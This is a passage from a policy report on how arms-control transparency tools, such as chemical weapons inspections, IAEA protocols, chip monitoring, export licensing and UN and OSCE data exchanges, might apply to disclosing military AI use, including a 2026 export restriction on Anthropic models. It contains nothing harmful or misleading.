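The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. A state that joins has 30 days to declare any stocks and the plants that produced them, and must then destroy both under inspection. It must also declare each year the civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists, or "schedules". States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to both military stores and chemical companies.

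That worried both armies and companies. The Italian institute IAI described a widely shared awareness that the treaty could pose a greater risk to confidential information than any earlier arms control treaty. The negotiators responded with a separate set of rules, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may take away only the minimum confidential information they need, and the OPCW shares it internally on a strict need-to-know basis. Other members that receive it must protect it at the same level of secrecy. The OPCW's head reports to all members every year on how the staff has handled it.

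The convention's most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, including a military base that nobody has declared. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable:

1. The accusing state explains its suspicion and gives the location. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
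2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the accused state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over this monitoring when they reach the perimeter.
3. The two sides can negotiate over where exactly the perimeter runs, first at the border and then for up to 72 hours at the site.
4. The inspectors must get inside no later than 108 hours after they entered the country.

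Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive things while still answering the inspectors' question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain share of the buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

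Suppose a navy laboratory is developing a secret sonar, and a neighbouring state suspects it of making nerve gas. The navy can cover the sonar and switch off the screens before inspectors arrive. The inspectors can still swab the benches and test the samples with an instrument that shows only whether it has found a banned chemical. If they ask what is under a large cover, the navy might lift one corner to show that the object isn't a chemical reactor. This way, the neighbour can check for nerve gas while the sonar stays secret.

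Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work in a real crisis, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested one in the treaty's first 24 years. Five years into the treaty, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that the United States had accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines the April 2018 attack in Douma, where a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a house and killed about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

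This reluctance is understandable. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, the accused can respond with a challenge of its own, and an inspection that finds nothing would appear to clear the accused. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

The convention's routine work has gone much better. In 2023 the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons, the last stockpile that any member had declared. But this process covers only what states choose to declare. The OPCW never accepted Syria's 2013 declaration as complete, and Britain accused Russia of using an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

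The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention itself allows a state to protect its secrets during an inspection, but not to refuse one.

### The US Additional Protocol

Before the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked nuclear material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that accepts it reports much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, uranium mining and certain exports. Inspectors can visit the declared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and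 take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so it didn't have to accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol. It signed a version in 1998, partly to answer complaints from countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections burdened their nuclear industries but not America's. The agreement took effect in 2009 and contains nearly all of the standard duties, making it broader than the versions the other four recognised nuclear powers accepted.

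The protocol also contains a national-security exclusion. The United States need not apply the protocol where this would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The US government decides which activities qualify, and it doesn't have to show inspectors that nothing improper is happening at a site it has excluded. If it prefers to let inspectors in, it can use managed access instead.

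An exclusion is a much bigger concession to secrecy than managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the navy laboratory example, the navy could hide its sonar but still had to answer the question about nerve gas. Under an exclusion, the inspectors could not ask that question.

The exclusion does little harm to the Additional Protocol. Everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, and the inspections were never supposed to find them. The agreement still gives the IAEA information about American civilian industry and makes it easier to ask other countries for the same. An agreement on military AI with the same clause would cover almost nothing, because the clause would exclude the activities the agreement was meant to address. The EU AI Act already has a similar structure, imposing duties on civilian uses but not on military ones.

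A combination might be more useful. A state could accept that an agreement covers its armed forces in principle, but exclude particular sites one at a time and tell the inspecting body how many it has excluded. Inspectors would then at least have reason to ask about a sudden jump, such as from five excluded sites to fifty.

### Why disclosure was bearable, and whether AI models are similar

The armed forces concerned accepted these exchanges for four reasons: inspectors had objects to count, each side received as much information as it gave, few people saw the details, and a standing body handled the information and any disputes. Inspectors would find AI models harder to count, and no comparable body exists for military AI.

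A missile takes months to build and can only be in one place, whereas anyone with access to an AI model can make identical copies in minutes. An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of a model file, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with the declared fingerprint. This would show which version the file was but not how many copies were running elsewhere, and even a tiny update to the model would change the fingerprint.

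Frequent updates are the easier part of this problem. New START supplemented its half-yearly lists with notifications, and software could automatically send a notification for each new version of a model.

Copying is harder to deal with, as challenge inspections show. The host can wait up to four and a half days after the inspectors arrive before letting them in. That is too short to dismantle a nerve gas plant and remove every trace, but a technician could delete a model or replace it with a harmless one in a few minutes. Exit monitoring wouldn't help either. It covers vehicles but not people leaving on foot or in private cars, so someone could carry the model out on a drive. Managed access even lets the host log off its computers, which an AI inspector would need to examine.

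States could count something more stable than model files, such as the commands that have AI targeting software in service. This measure would be crude, like the past practice of counting a bomber with 20 weapons as one warhead, but two governments could still agree on it. Checking it would again require opening secret networks.

New START was fair because the two arsenals were similar in size and each side needed to know much the same things about the other. With AI, neither side could tell whether the other's declaration was complete, so an exchange that looked fair might be very unequal. Inspections would add to the inequality because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, closed states lose more from them.

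Reciprocity is also a weakness, because one side can end the exchange for both. The United States stopped sending its half-yearly data within a month or so of Russia's suspension. But the State Department kept sending its annual report on New START, with a classified annex, to two Senate committees. The Senate had made that report a condition of approving the treaty in 2010, and Russia's actions did not affect the requirement. A state that wants lasting disclosure of its military AI would do better to start with reports required by its own legislature.

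The rules on who sees the data are the easiest to copy. An AI agreement could let governments publish totals, give the other party more detail and forbid it to pass anything on, as New START did. It could also adopt the OPCW's need-to-know rule almost word for word. But the other party is also the likely enemy, and confidentiality rules can't protect information that the recipient could itself use against the country that disclosed it. Russia couldn't stop an American warhead by learning that a missile carried three of them, but it could exploit a targeting model's weaknesses if it learned what they were.

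The OPCW is a standing body with inspectors, laboratories and a yearly budget of 80.5 million euros, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. It kept working after Syria and Russia were accused of breaking the rules. New START had only a commission of the two parties, which stopped meeting once one of them refused to attend. No international body has the right to inspect military AI, and one would need a permanent technical staff just to keep up with new models.

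Perhaps the most important difference is that managed access works because inspectors have a narrow question, such as whether there is nerve gas in a building, and most of a site's secrets have nothing to do with the answer. Countries have not agreed to ban or limit any particular use of language models in war, so inspectors would have no such question. If they asked how an army chooses its targets, they would be asking for the secret itself. A narrower rule would make inspection more practical. If states agreed that no AI model may have the ability to launch nuclear weapons, for example, an inspector could check whether any model is connected to the launch controls without seeing the rest of the system.

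### Civilian and military uses of the same thing

Chemicals are the closest parallel to a model that both a benefits office and a targeting cell can use. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water, but the Syrian air force also dropped it on people. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose, so chlorine is legal at a waterworks but illegal in a bomb. However, the regular declarations are based mainly on lists of chemicals, which leave out chlorine because it is too common to track.

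The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their purpose, but its verification mostly tracks specific substances. That works tolerably for nerve agents, which have almost no civilian use, but badly for chlorine, which has many. General language models are much more like chlorine. A declaration that an army has one would provide very little information, because nearly every large organisation does.

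New START's inspectors could assume that a long-range missile in a silo was there to carry warheads. Inspectors could not infer the use of a server in a defence ministry in the same way, because it might run a payroll program in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon with no visible physical change.

### Proposals to monitor chips and data centres

Researchers who want verifiable international agreements on AI have mostly proposed monitoring hardware instead of models, which avoids much of the counting problem. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

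*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows from nuclear arms control. It proposes monitoring everything that enters and leaves a data centre, as American inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile factory under START I. New START dropped this permanent presence. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration had agreed to end it and Russia refused to bring it back. The 2025 paper rates such monitoring of data centres as highly feasible within two years, since they already have fences and cameras that both sides could monitor jointly. International inspectors could also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to make sure that nobody adds, removes or modifies any.

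Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check which training runs they are used for. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of the whole training run. An inspector could later examine a random sample of chips and test whether the declared run would have produced their fingerprints. A hidden training run would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the records. New START inspections used similar logic, in that a small random sample made a false declaration risky.

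*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the large-scale deployment of models as well as their development. It sets out six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another may still detect the violation. States might use these layers to check, for instance, that nobody deploys a powerful model widely before testing it for dangerous abilities, but some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

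The most recent of these works, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), classifies methods of verification and enforcement. (A GPU is the type of chip most used for AI.) Its sources range from intelligence manuals to data sheets for prefabricated data centres. Such centres could hinder inspectors, because a state could use them to spread its chips over many small sites instead of one large one that satellites would easily find.

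All of these proposals mainly cover how much computing a state does, which models it trains, and in some cases which models it runs at scale. They were not designed to show what an army uses a model for, and would do so poorly.

One reason is that the work needs little hardware. Grok processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, an average of about 23,000 a second. If a server with eight advanced chips can handle 5,000 tokens a second, which is an assumed figure, five servers with 40 chips between them could do the work. Even if the true requirement were ten times as large, the 400 chips would fit in an ordinary machine room. A monitoring system for clusters of many thousands of chips would probably miss them. An agreement could set a much lower threshold, but inspectors would then have to visit universities, hospitals and film studios as well as military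 sites.

A second limitation is that even perfect monitoring of every military server would reveal only the model and the volume of use, two of the six things a government could disclose about military AI. Suppose inspectors established that a particular language model had processed two billion tokens on a secret network in one day. They would still know nothing about test results, waivers or incidents, and they couldn't tell whether the tokens were staff summaries or proposed targets. To learn how the model was used, they would have to read what the analysts had typed, which an army is unlikely to show to a rival's inspectors.

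## Arms export licensing and transfer reports

Export licensing depends on armies' willingness to tell foreign sellers a good deal about their plans in order to buy weapons, even when they would never let a rival's inspectors see how they use those weapons. The exporting government asks who the buyer is, what the item is for and whether the buyer will keep it, and sometimes sends officials to check. It then passes some of the answers to its legislature, other governments and the public.

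### One sale through the American system

On 12 November 2025 the US government notified Congress that Denmark wanted to buy up to 340 AIM-9X Block II Sidewinders, which are short-range air-to-air missiles. The notice, available on the government's publishing site govinfo, follows a fixed form with fields for the buyer, the value, the items, the US service handling the case, earlier related sales and any commission paid to an agent. An annex describes how sensitive the technology is, and a "policy justification" gives the reasons for the sale.

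Denmark was buying from the US government, through what American law calls a foreign military sale. It could buy other equipment directly from a manufacturer, which would need a licence from the State Department. Both routes limit what the buyer can do with the equipment. A government-to-government contract restricts the weapons to purposes such as self-defence and forbids the buyer to pass them on without American consent. In a commercial sale, the manufacturer states the purpose in its licence application. For more sensitive equipment, the buyer also signs an end-user certificate confirming that it is the final user and won't re-export the goods.

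Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to notify Congress before it concludes or licenses a large arms sale. The table gives the thresholds and waiting periods from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). "Major defence equipment" means, roughly, weapons that were especially expensive to develop or produce.

| | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | Other buyers |
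|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defence articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction (government sales) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (commercial licences) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Waiting period | 15 days | 30 days |

Congress can block a sale during the waiting period by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and no such resolution has ever stopped a sale. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed all three.

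Congress has more influence at an earlier, confidential stage. The State Department tells the two foreign affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a member raises serious concerns, the department generally waits, although the law doesn't require it to. The threat of a public defeat can also change a sale. In 1986 President Reagan vetoed a resolution blocking a missile sale to Saudi Arabia but dropped the controversial Stingers from the package the same day.

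The public sees much of this paperwork. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has the notices printed in the Congressional Record, and any senator can read a classified annex in the committee's office. Since February 2026, the State Department has also posted new government-to-government notices on its website, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Major Arms Sales* (2026). Notices of commercial licences can take much longer to appear. On 17 February 2026, the State Department (2026) published 49 of them at once, the earliest from July 2025.

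### The emergency waiver

The president can skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate sale. Congress still gets the notice and a "detailed justification". Both Trump and Biden used this power, for buyers including Ukraine and Israel.

During the war with Iran, on 6 March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the emergency waiver of congressional review to approve nearly $660 million in weapons for Israel. Two weeks later the State Department used it for at least $16.5 billion in possible sales to the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait, Responsible Statecraft reported. Its article objected that many of the weapons had not yet been built, which makes it harder to see why the sales couldn't wait 15 or 30 days.

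On 1 May Rubio declared another emergency. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) reported the total first announced. Within a week, Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026) reported that the real total was three times as much. A congressional aide confirmed that lawmakers had received notice, but the public was initially told of only about a third of the value.

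Some lawmakers want fewer notices. *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (Shetty, 2025) reports that a House committee voted 27 to 23 to approve a bill raising the thresholds. *Amendments to Arms Export Control Act* (Zinke, 2026) proposed raising the $14 million threshold to $30 million. There is a case for some increase, since Congress set the $14 million figure in 1981 and prices have more than tripled since.

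### Checking on the buyer

After delivery, two US departments check whether buyers keep their promises, a process called end-use monitoring. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales and also makes checks before licensing and before shipment. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers government sales. For the most sensitive items, such as night-vision devices, its officials inspect storage sites and compare serial numbers with their records.

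The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that more than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable. The share fell to less than a third in 2025. Officials choose cases that already look suspicious, and an unfavourable result can simply mean that they couldn't confirm who the buyer was, so these figures don't show what share of American arms exports are diverted.

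The United States has a poor record of following up violations. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025. The State Department has to investigate them and report to Congress, but it had never specified which types of incident the Pentagon should pass on. The Intercept (2025) noted that Pentagon staff abroad told the auditors they used "professional judgment" to decide. The State Department had reported several violations to Congress, but GAO found that the department could not show it had assessed other incidents. The department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations.

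War makes monitoring harder but not impossible. In Ukraine, early Pentagon reviews found gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons, and later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff. The Pentagon's inspector general also criticised the oversight of sensitive equipment sent to Israel during the war in Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post, the inspector general stressed that incomplete monitoring doesn't imply that Israel misused any of it.

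Even when monitoring is done well, inspectors check whether the buyer still has the item and is obeying the terms of the transfer, but they don't systematically ask how well it works. Hill (2025) explains this gap in an article on another GAO report, which covers older equipment that the United States gives or sells to its partners. Defence officials agreed that feedback from those partners would be useful, but they don't routinely collect it.

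### What exporting states tell each other

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, is a forum where 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States and Russia but not China. Every six months, members tell each other about deliveries of major weapons to countries outside the group. They also report dual-use licences they have refused. For items on a list of sensitive goods, a member reports each refusal individually, normally within 30 days and at most 60. If another member then approves essentially the same sale within three years, it must report the approval.

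The last rule exposes members that make sales another member has refused. If Germany refuses to sell a machine to a suspicious buyer and Italy sells that buyer the same machine a year later, Germany finds out, although the rule doesn't prevent the sale. The exchanges are confidential, so the public learns almost nothing from them. Members decide by consensus, which lets Russia block changes to the common lists.

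The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 has more than 110 parties. Article 13 requires each of them to report its exports and imports of eight categories of conventional arms every year by 31 May. Seven of the categories come from the older UN Register of Conventional Arms. A state can report either what it authorised or what it actually shipped, and may leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information". It doesn't have to mark what it has left out, so readers can't tell an omission from a year without sales.

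The Arms Trade Treaty requires an annual report, but there is no penalty for not sending one, and compliance has declined. More than four in five of the states that owed a report for 2015, the first year covered, sent one. By the early 2020s, roughly three in five did. Only a couple of the first reports were private, meaning only the treaty's parties could read them, compared with between a quarter and a third of the later ones. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

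None of the eight categories covers software by itself, so a targeting system sold separately isn't covered. A combat aircraft is covered whether or not an AI model helps its pilot.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation covers software, including some unlisted software. Its rules on "cyber-surveillance items" cover products specially designed to watch people secretly through data from information and telecommunication systems. A company needs a licence to export an unlisted item of this kind if its government warns that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the company learns of such a use through its own checks, it must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

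The European Commission publishes an annual report on dual-use exports. For cyber-surveillance items, the report must give the number of licence applications by type of item, member state and destination, and the decisions on them. Member states can withhold defence and national security information, and licensing figures take about two years to come out. Still, the report is the closest equivalent to a public register of requests to export surveillance software. The report would not cover a general language model that a police force used to search intercepted messages, because the model was not specially designed for surveillance.

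### An export file for a targeting model

In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, an AI targeting system, from an American company. If the full export procedure applied when an ally made such a purchase, it would produce information on some of the six items a government could disclose about military AI.

| Item | What the export paperwork would contain |
|---|---|
| Model in use | A description of the product, perhaps without the model's name |
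| Purpose | What the buyer declares |
| Volume of use | The value or number of licences, not how often anyone uses them |
| Test results | None required |
| Waivers | Emergency waivers of the review period, but not of safety tests |
| Incidents | Breaches of the sale's terms, but not false detections |

The biggest advantage of export licensing over the transparency laws is that a licence requires someone to write down what an army wants targeting software for. The EU AI Act exempts such software altogether, whether the army is foreign or domestic.

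Price thresholds work poorly for software. An ally could spend $99 million on a system that doesn't count as major defence equipment without a notice to Congress, and a few hundred licences would cost far less than that. Section 36 also doesn't normally apply to commercial language models, because they aren't on the State Department's list of military items.

Updates are a further problem. For ten years after the first notice, the executive must tell Congress at least 45 days before delivery if an item's technology has improved beyond the "level of sensitivity or capability described" in that notice. The Congressional Record (2026) for 20 May contains one of these notices. The test is good because it depends on what the item can do rather than on its name. However, a company that releases a new model every two months would spend most of its time waiting, and the rule does not cover upgrades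 after delivery, when most software changes. A short report after each significant upgrade would work better.

### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The hardest question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet. The US government took a position on this in June 2026.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that imposed a licence requirement on exports and transfers of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) instead describes the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short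 notice, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The administration disagreed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the method could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The letter contained no technical details that would settle the matter.

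The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that the government doesn't publish these letters and that they usually concern particular foreign customers. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

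On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's reference to an annex listing the approved organisations. These were over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the original controls altogether. "A license is no longer required", he wrote of both models in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

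Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised in return to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of methods that bypass safeguards. An export rule had therefore produced more disclosure within three weeks, but only from the company to the government, which didn't have to tell anyone how its own agencies were using Mythos.

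### Whether access is an export

Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department needed this "deemed export" rule to reach foreign users in America. But someone who sends a question to Fable gets an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. Mayer Brown notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside its export rules.

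The government's best argument is that a foreign user could use distillation, which means training their own model on millions of answers from a better one, to obtain much of that model's ability without access to its weights. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that runs on a computer, yet the rules explicitly exclude that version from deemed exports. It's hard to see why the possibility of copying should count for a chatbot if it doesn't count for ordinary software.

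Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he thought a control on particular outputs might be lawful, because the rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. That theory can't easily support the letter, which restricted the models as a whole without identifying any dangerous output.

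The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter itself applied to foreigners everywhere, including Canadians. One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The critics have the better legal case, and Congress has given them some support.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. The bureau probably lacks that power now, since the bill would otherwise hardly be needed.

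### Where the rules stand

The withdrawal of the June letter ended the restriction but did not settle the legal question, and it does not prevent Commerce from sending another letter to Anthropic or a competitor.

The bureau has since moved away from controlling models by rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list for the first time. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, but it did not remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

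The November rule controls remote access to chips instead. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the licence applies to the physical shipment of chips, the rule doesn't depend on whether remote access counts as an export. It also covers later changes of use, so a data centre can't start with Brazilian customers and quietly switch to Chinese ones.

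The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. We estimated earlier that 40 to 400 chips could handle all of the Pentagon's daily traffic with Grok on its top-secret network. A foreign army could therefore run a similar service on rented chips without reaching the threshold.

### Transfer standards and leaks

When the United States sells conventional weapons, its policy is to consider the risk that the buyer will use them against civilians. According to the Just Security analysis of the Senate's military AI bills, no comparable standards seem to exist for AI, and without them military AI could spread as armed drones did. The analysis suggests the controls on spyware as a possible model.

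Sceptics reply that software gets past export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI this way. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the American export-control system, argues that loose controls let the technology reach hostile states, while strict ones encourage buyers to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. Differences between countries' controls add to the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that American controls still don't match those of some allies, particularly on chipmaking equipment.

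The sceptics are probably right that licensing can't keep a capable model away from a determined army, especially when good models are free to download. But their argument is weaker against using licences to gather information. A duty to report a sale to a foreign defence ministry is useful even if the ministry could have found a similar model elsewhere. Wassenaar's rule on undercutting similarly exposes a sale without preventing it.

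The information a licence could reveal depends heavily on how the buyer gets the model. If a company delivers the weights, the transaction fits the ordinary meaning of "export", but the buyer can copy the file and inspectors have no serial numbers to check. If the company sells access to a model on its own servers, the transaction fits the legal term poorly, but monitoring is much easier than for a missile because the company receives every request and can cut off a buyer that breaks the terms. A law aimed at disclosure should therefore cover military access explicitly instead of relying on a strained reading of "export". Armies that want secrecy would presumably insist on getting the weights.

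Export licensing applies only when something goes to a foreign recipient, and no redrafting of thresholds or definitions would change that. Denmark has to accept American conditions on its Sidewinder missiles and let American officials check on them, but the US Navy needs no licence to use the same missile. The same would be true of a targeting model. An export regime could reach the exporter's own forces only indirectly, if a foreign buyer demanded those forces' test results and incident records before agreeing to the sale.

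## Voluntary declarations between states and proposals for military AI

Export licensing does not cover a state's own forces, but governments have long shared some information about those forces through confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary and unverified and are meant to reduce mistrust. Nearly every international text on military AI takes this approach, so the older exchanges give a fair idea of what to expect from the new ones.

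### The older exchanges

| | UN Register of Conventional Arms | Biological Weapons Convention measures | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states report | Yearly exports and imports of major weapons | Yearly forms on laboratories, biodefence, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants | Yearly data on forces and major weapons, and notice of large exercises |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Other members, and the public if the state agrees | The other participating states |
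| Check | None | None | A few inspections and visits |
| Participation | Over 110 states a year in the early 2000s, 41 in 2021, 65 in 2024 | 17 states in 1987, 113 in 2024 | 51 of 57 states in 2023 |

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after the Gulf War convinced governments that a large build-up of arms could help start a war. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) reports that nobody voted against it. The UN asks every member to report by 31 May how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons it exported and imported in the previous year. A country that buys 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same seller can report them as 25 tanks. A country with no trade to report should send a "nil" report, which Vietnam did for 16 of the 23 years it reported.

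Even this modest request has lost support. Wezeman and Wezeman report in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* that participation fell by more than half between the early 2000s and 2021. It recovered to 70 states in 2023. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 74 states that year and 65 in 2024.

Much of the decline in reporting seems to have administrative causes. South East Asian officials complained to Wezeman and colleagues that the UN's request usually arrives in February, which leaves them about three months to collect figures from several agencies. Staff turnover and a lack of training made this harder. The United States missed its 2022 report because of staffing problems and sent two years' worth in 2023. Reporting recovered that year after UNODA made a special effort to encourage it, which would probably not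 have worked on governments determined to keep their arms trade secret.

Secrecy probably matters more for the other things the UN invites states to report. Of the 70 states that reported in 2023, only 12 gave figures for the weapons they held, and only four for weapons they had bought from their own industry. States are far more willing to report what they trade, which the other party to the deal already knows, than what their own armed forces have. The trade figures are also incomplete. The American report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft, but Wezeman and Wezeman found public evidence of at least 17 more.

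President Trump has since ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies, including the UN Register. In the order of 7 January, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he described them all as contrary to American interests without giving a separate reason for each.

UNODA has estimated that the Register captures about 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume. That estimate relied on steady reporting by the largest exporters. The United States accounts for roughly two-fifths of the world's major arms exports, and Russia didn't report in 2023. Buyers' reports can fill some of the gap, since buyer and seller should both report each sale, but Saudi Arabia has never reported and Qatar has reported only three times.

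### Biological weapons and the Vienna Document

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information instead. Each year they are meant to submit forms on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine plants and any past weapons work. Participation reached a record in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). About three in five members now take part, so participation in a voluntary exchange doesn't have to decline over time.

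States can make false declarations on the forms. The Soviet Union took part from the first year while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its form for 1992, after a defector had described it to Western intelligence and the Soviet state had collapsed. The false declarations did not expose the programme, but they made it harder for Moscow to explain the programme away later as an oversight.

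The Vienna Document covers the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It is the strictest of these exchanges, because participants have made a political commitment to report and can carry out a small number of inspections. They exchange data on their forces every year and must give 42 days' notice of exercises above certain sizes. If an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops, they must also invite observers. Russia announced that its 2017 Zapad exercise would involve 12,700 troops, but Western governments thought the real number was several times higher.

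The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity, with a reply due within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded on 24 February. The procedure couldn't stop the invasion, but it made Russia's silence usable as evidence, because other governments knew which question Russia had declined to answer and when the answer was due. A general promise to be transparent would not have provided that evidence. By 2023 Russia had dropped out of the OSCE exchanges.

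### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. By late 2024 almost 60 states had endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, but not China or Russia. The declaration isn't binding, but it covers military AI generally, including decision-support software such as Maven as well as autonomous weapons.

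The word "transparent" appears in a measure on how states develop military AI systems, whose methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". An endorsing state could fully satisfy this measure without informing its legislature, its allies or the public, so it does not provide for usage disclosure.

In a later clause, endorsing states promise to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". This is one of the few commitments to disclose anything in any of the texts, but it covers the measures, such as training and legal reviews, and not the use of AI. A government could release its training policy without disclosing which models it had used in war. The clause also sets no format or deadline, and each state decides what is "appropriate". It would not have obliged the United States to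 disclose Grok's role in the Iran war, for example.

### The REAIM summits

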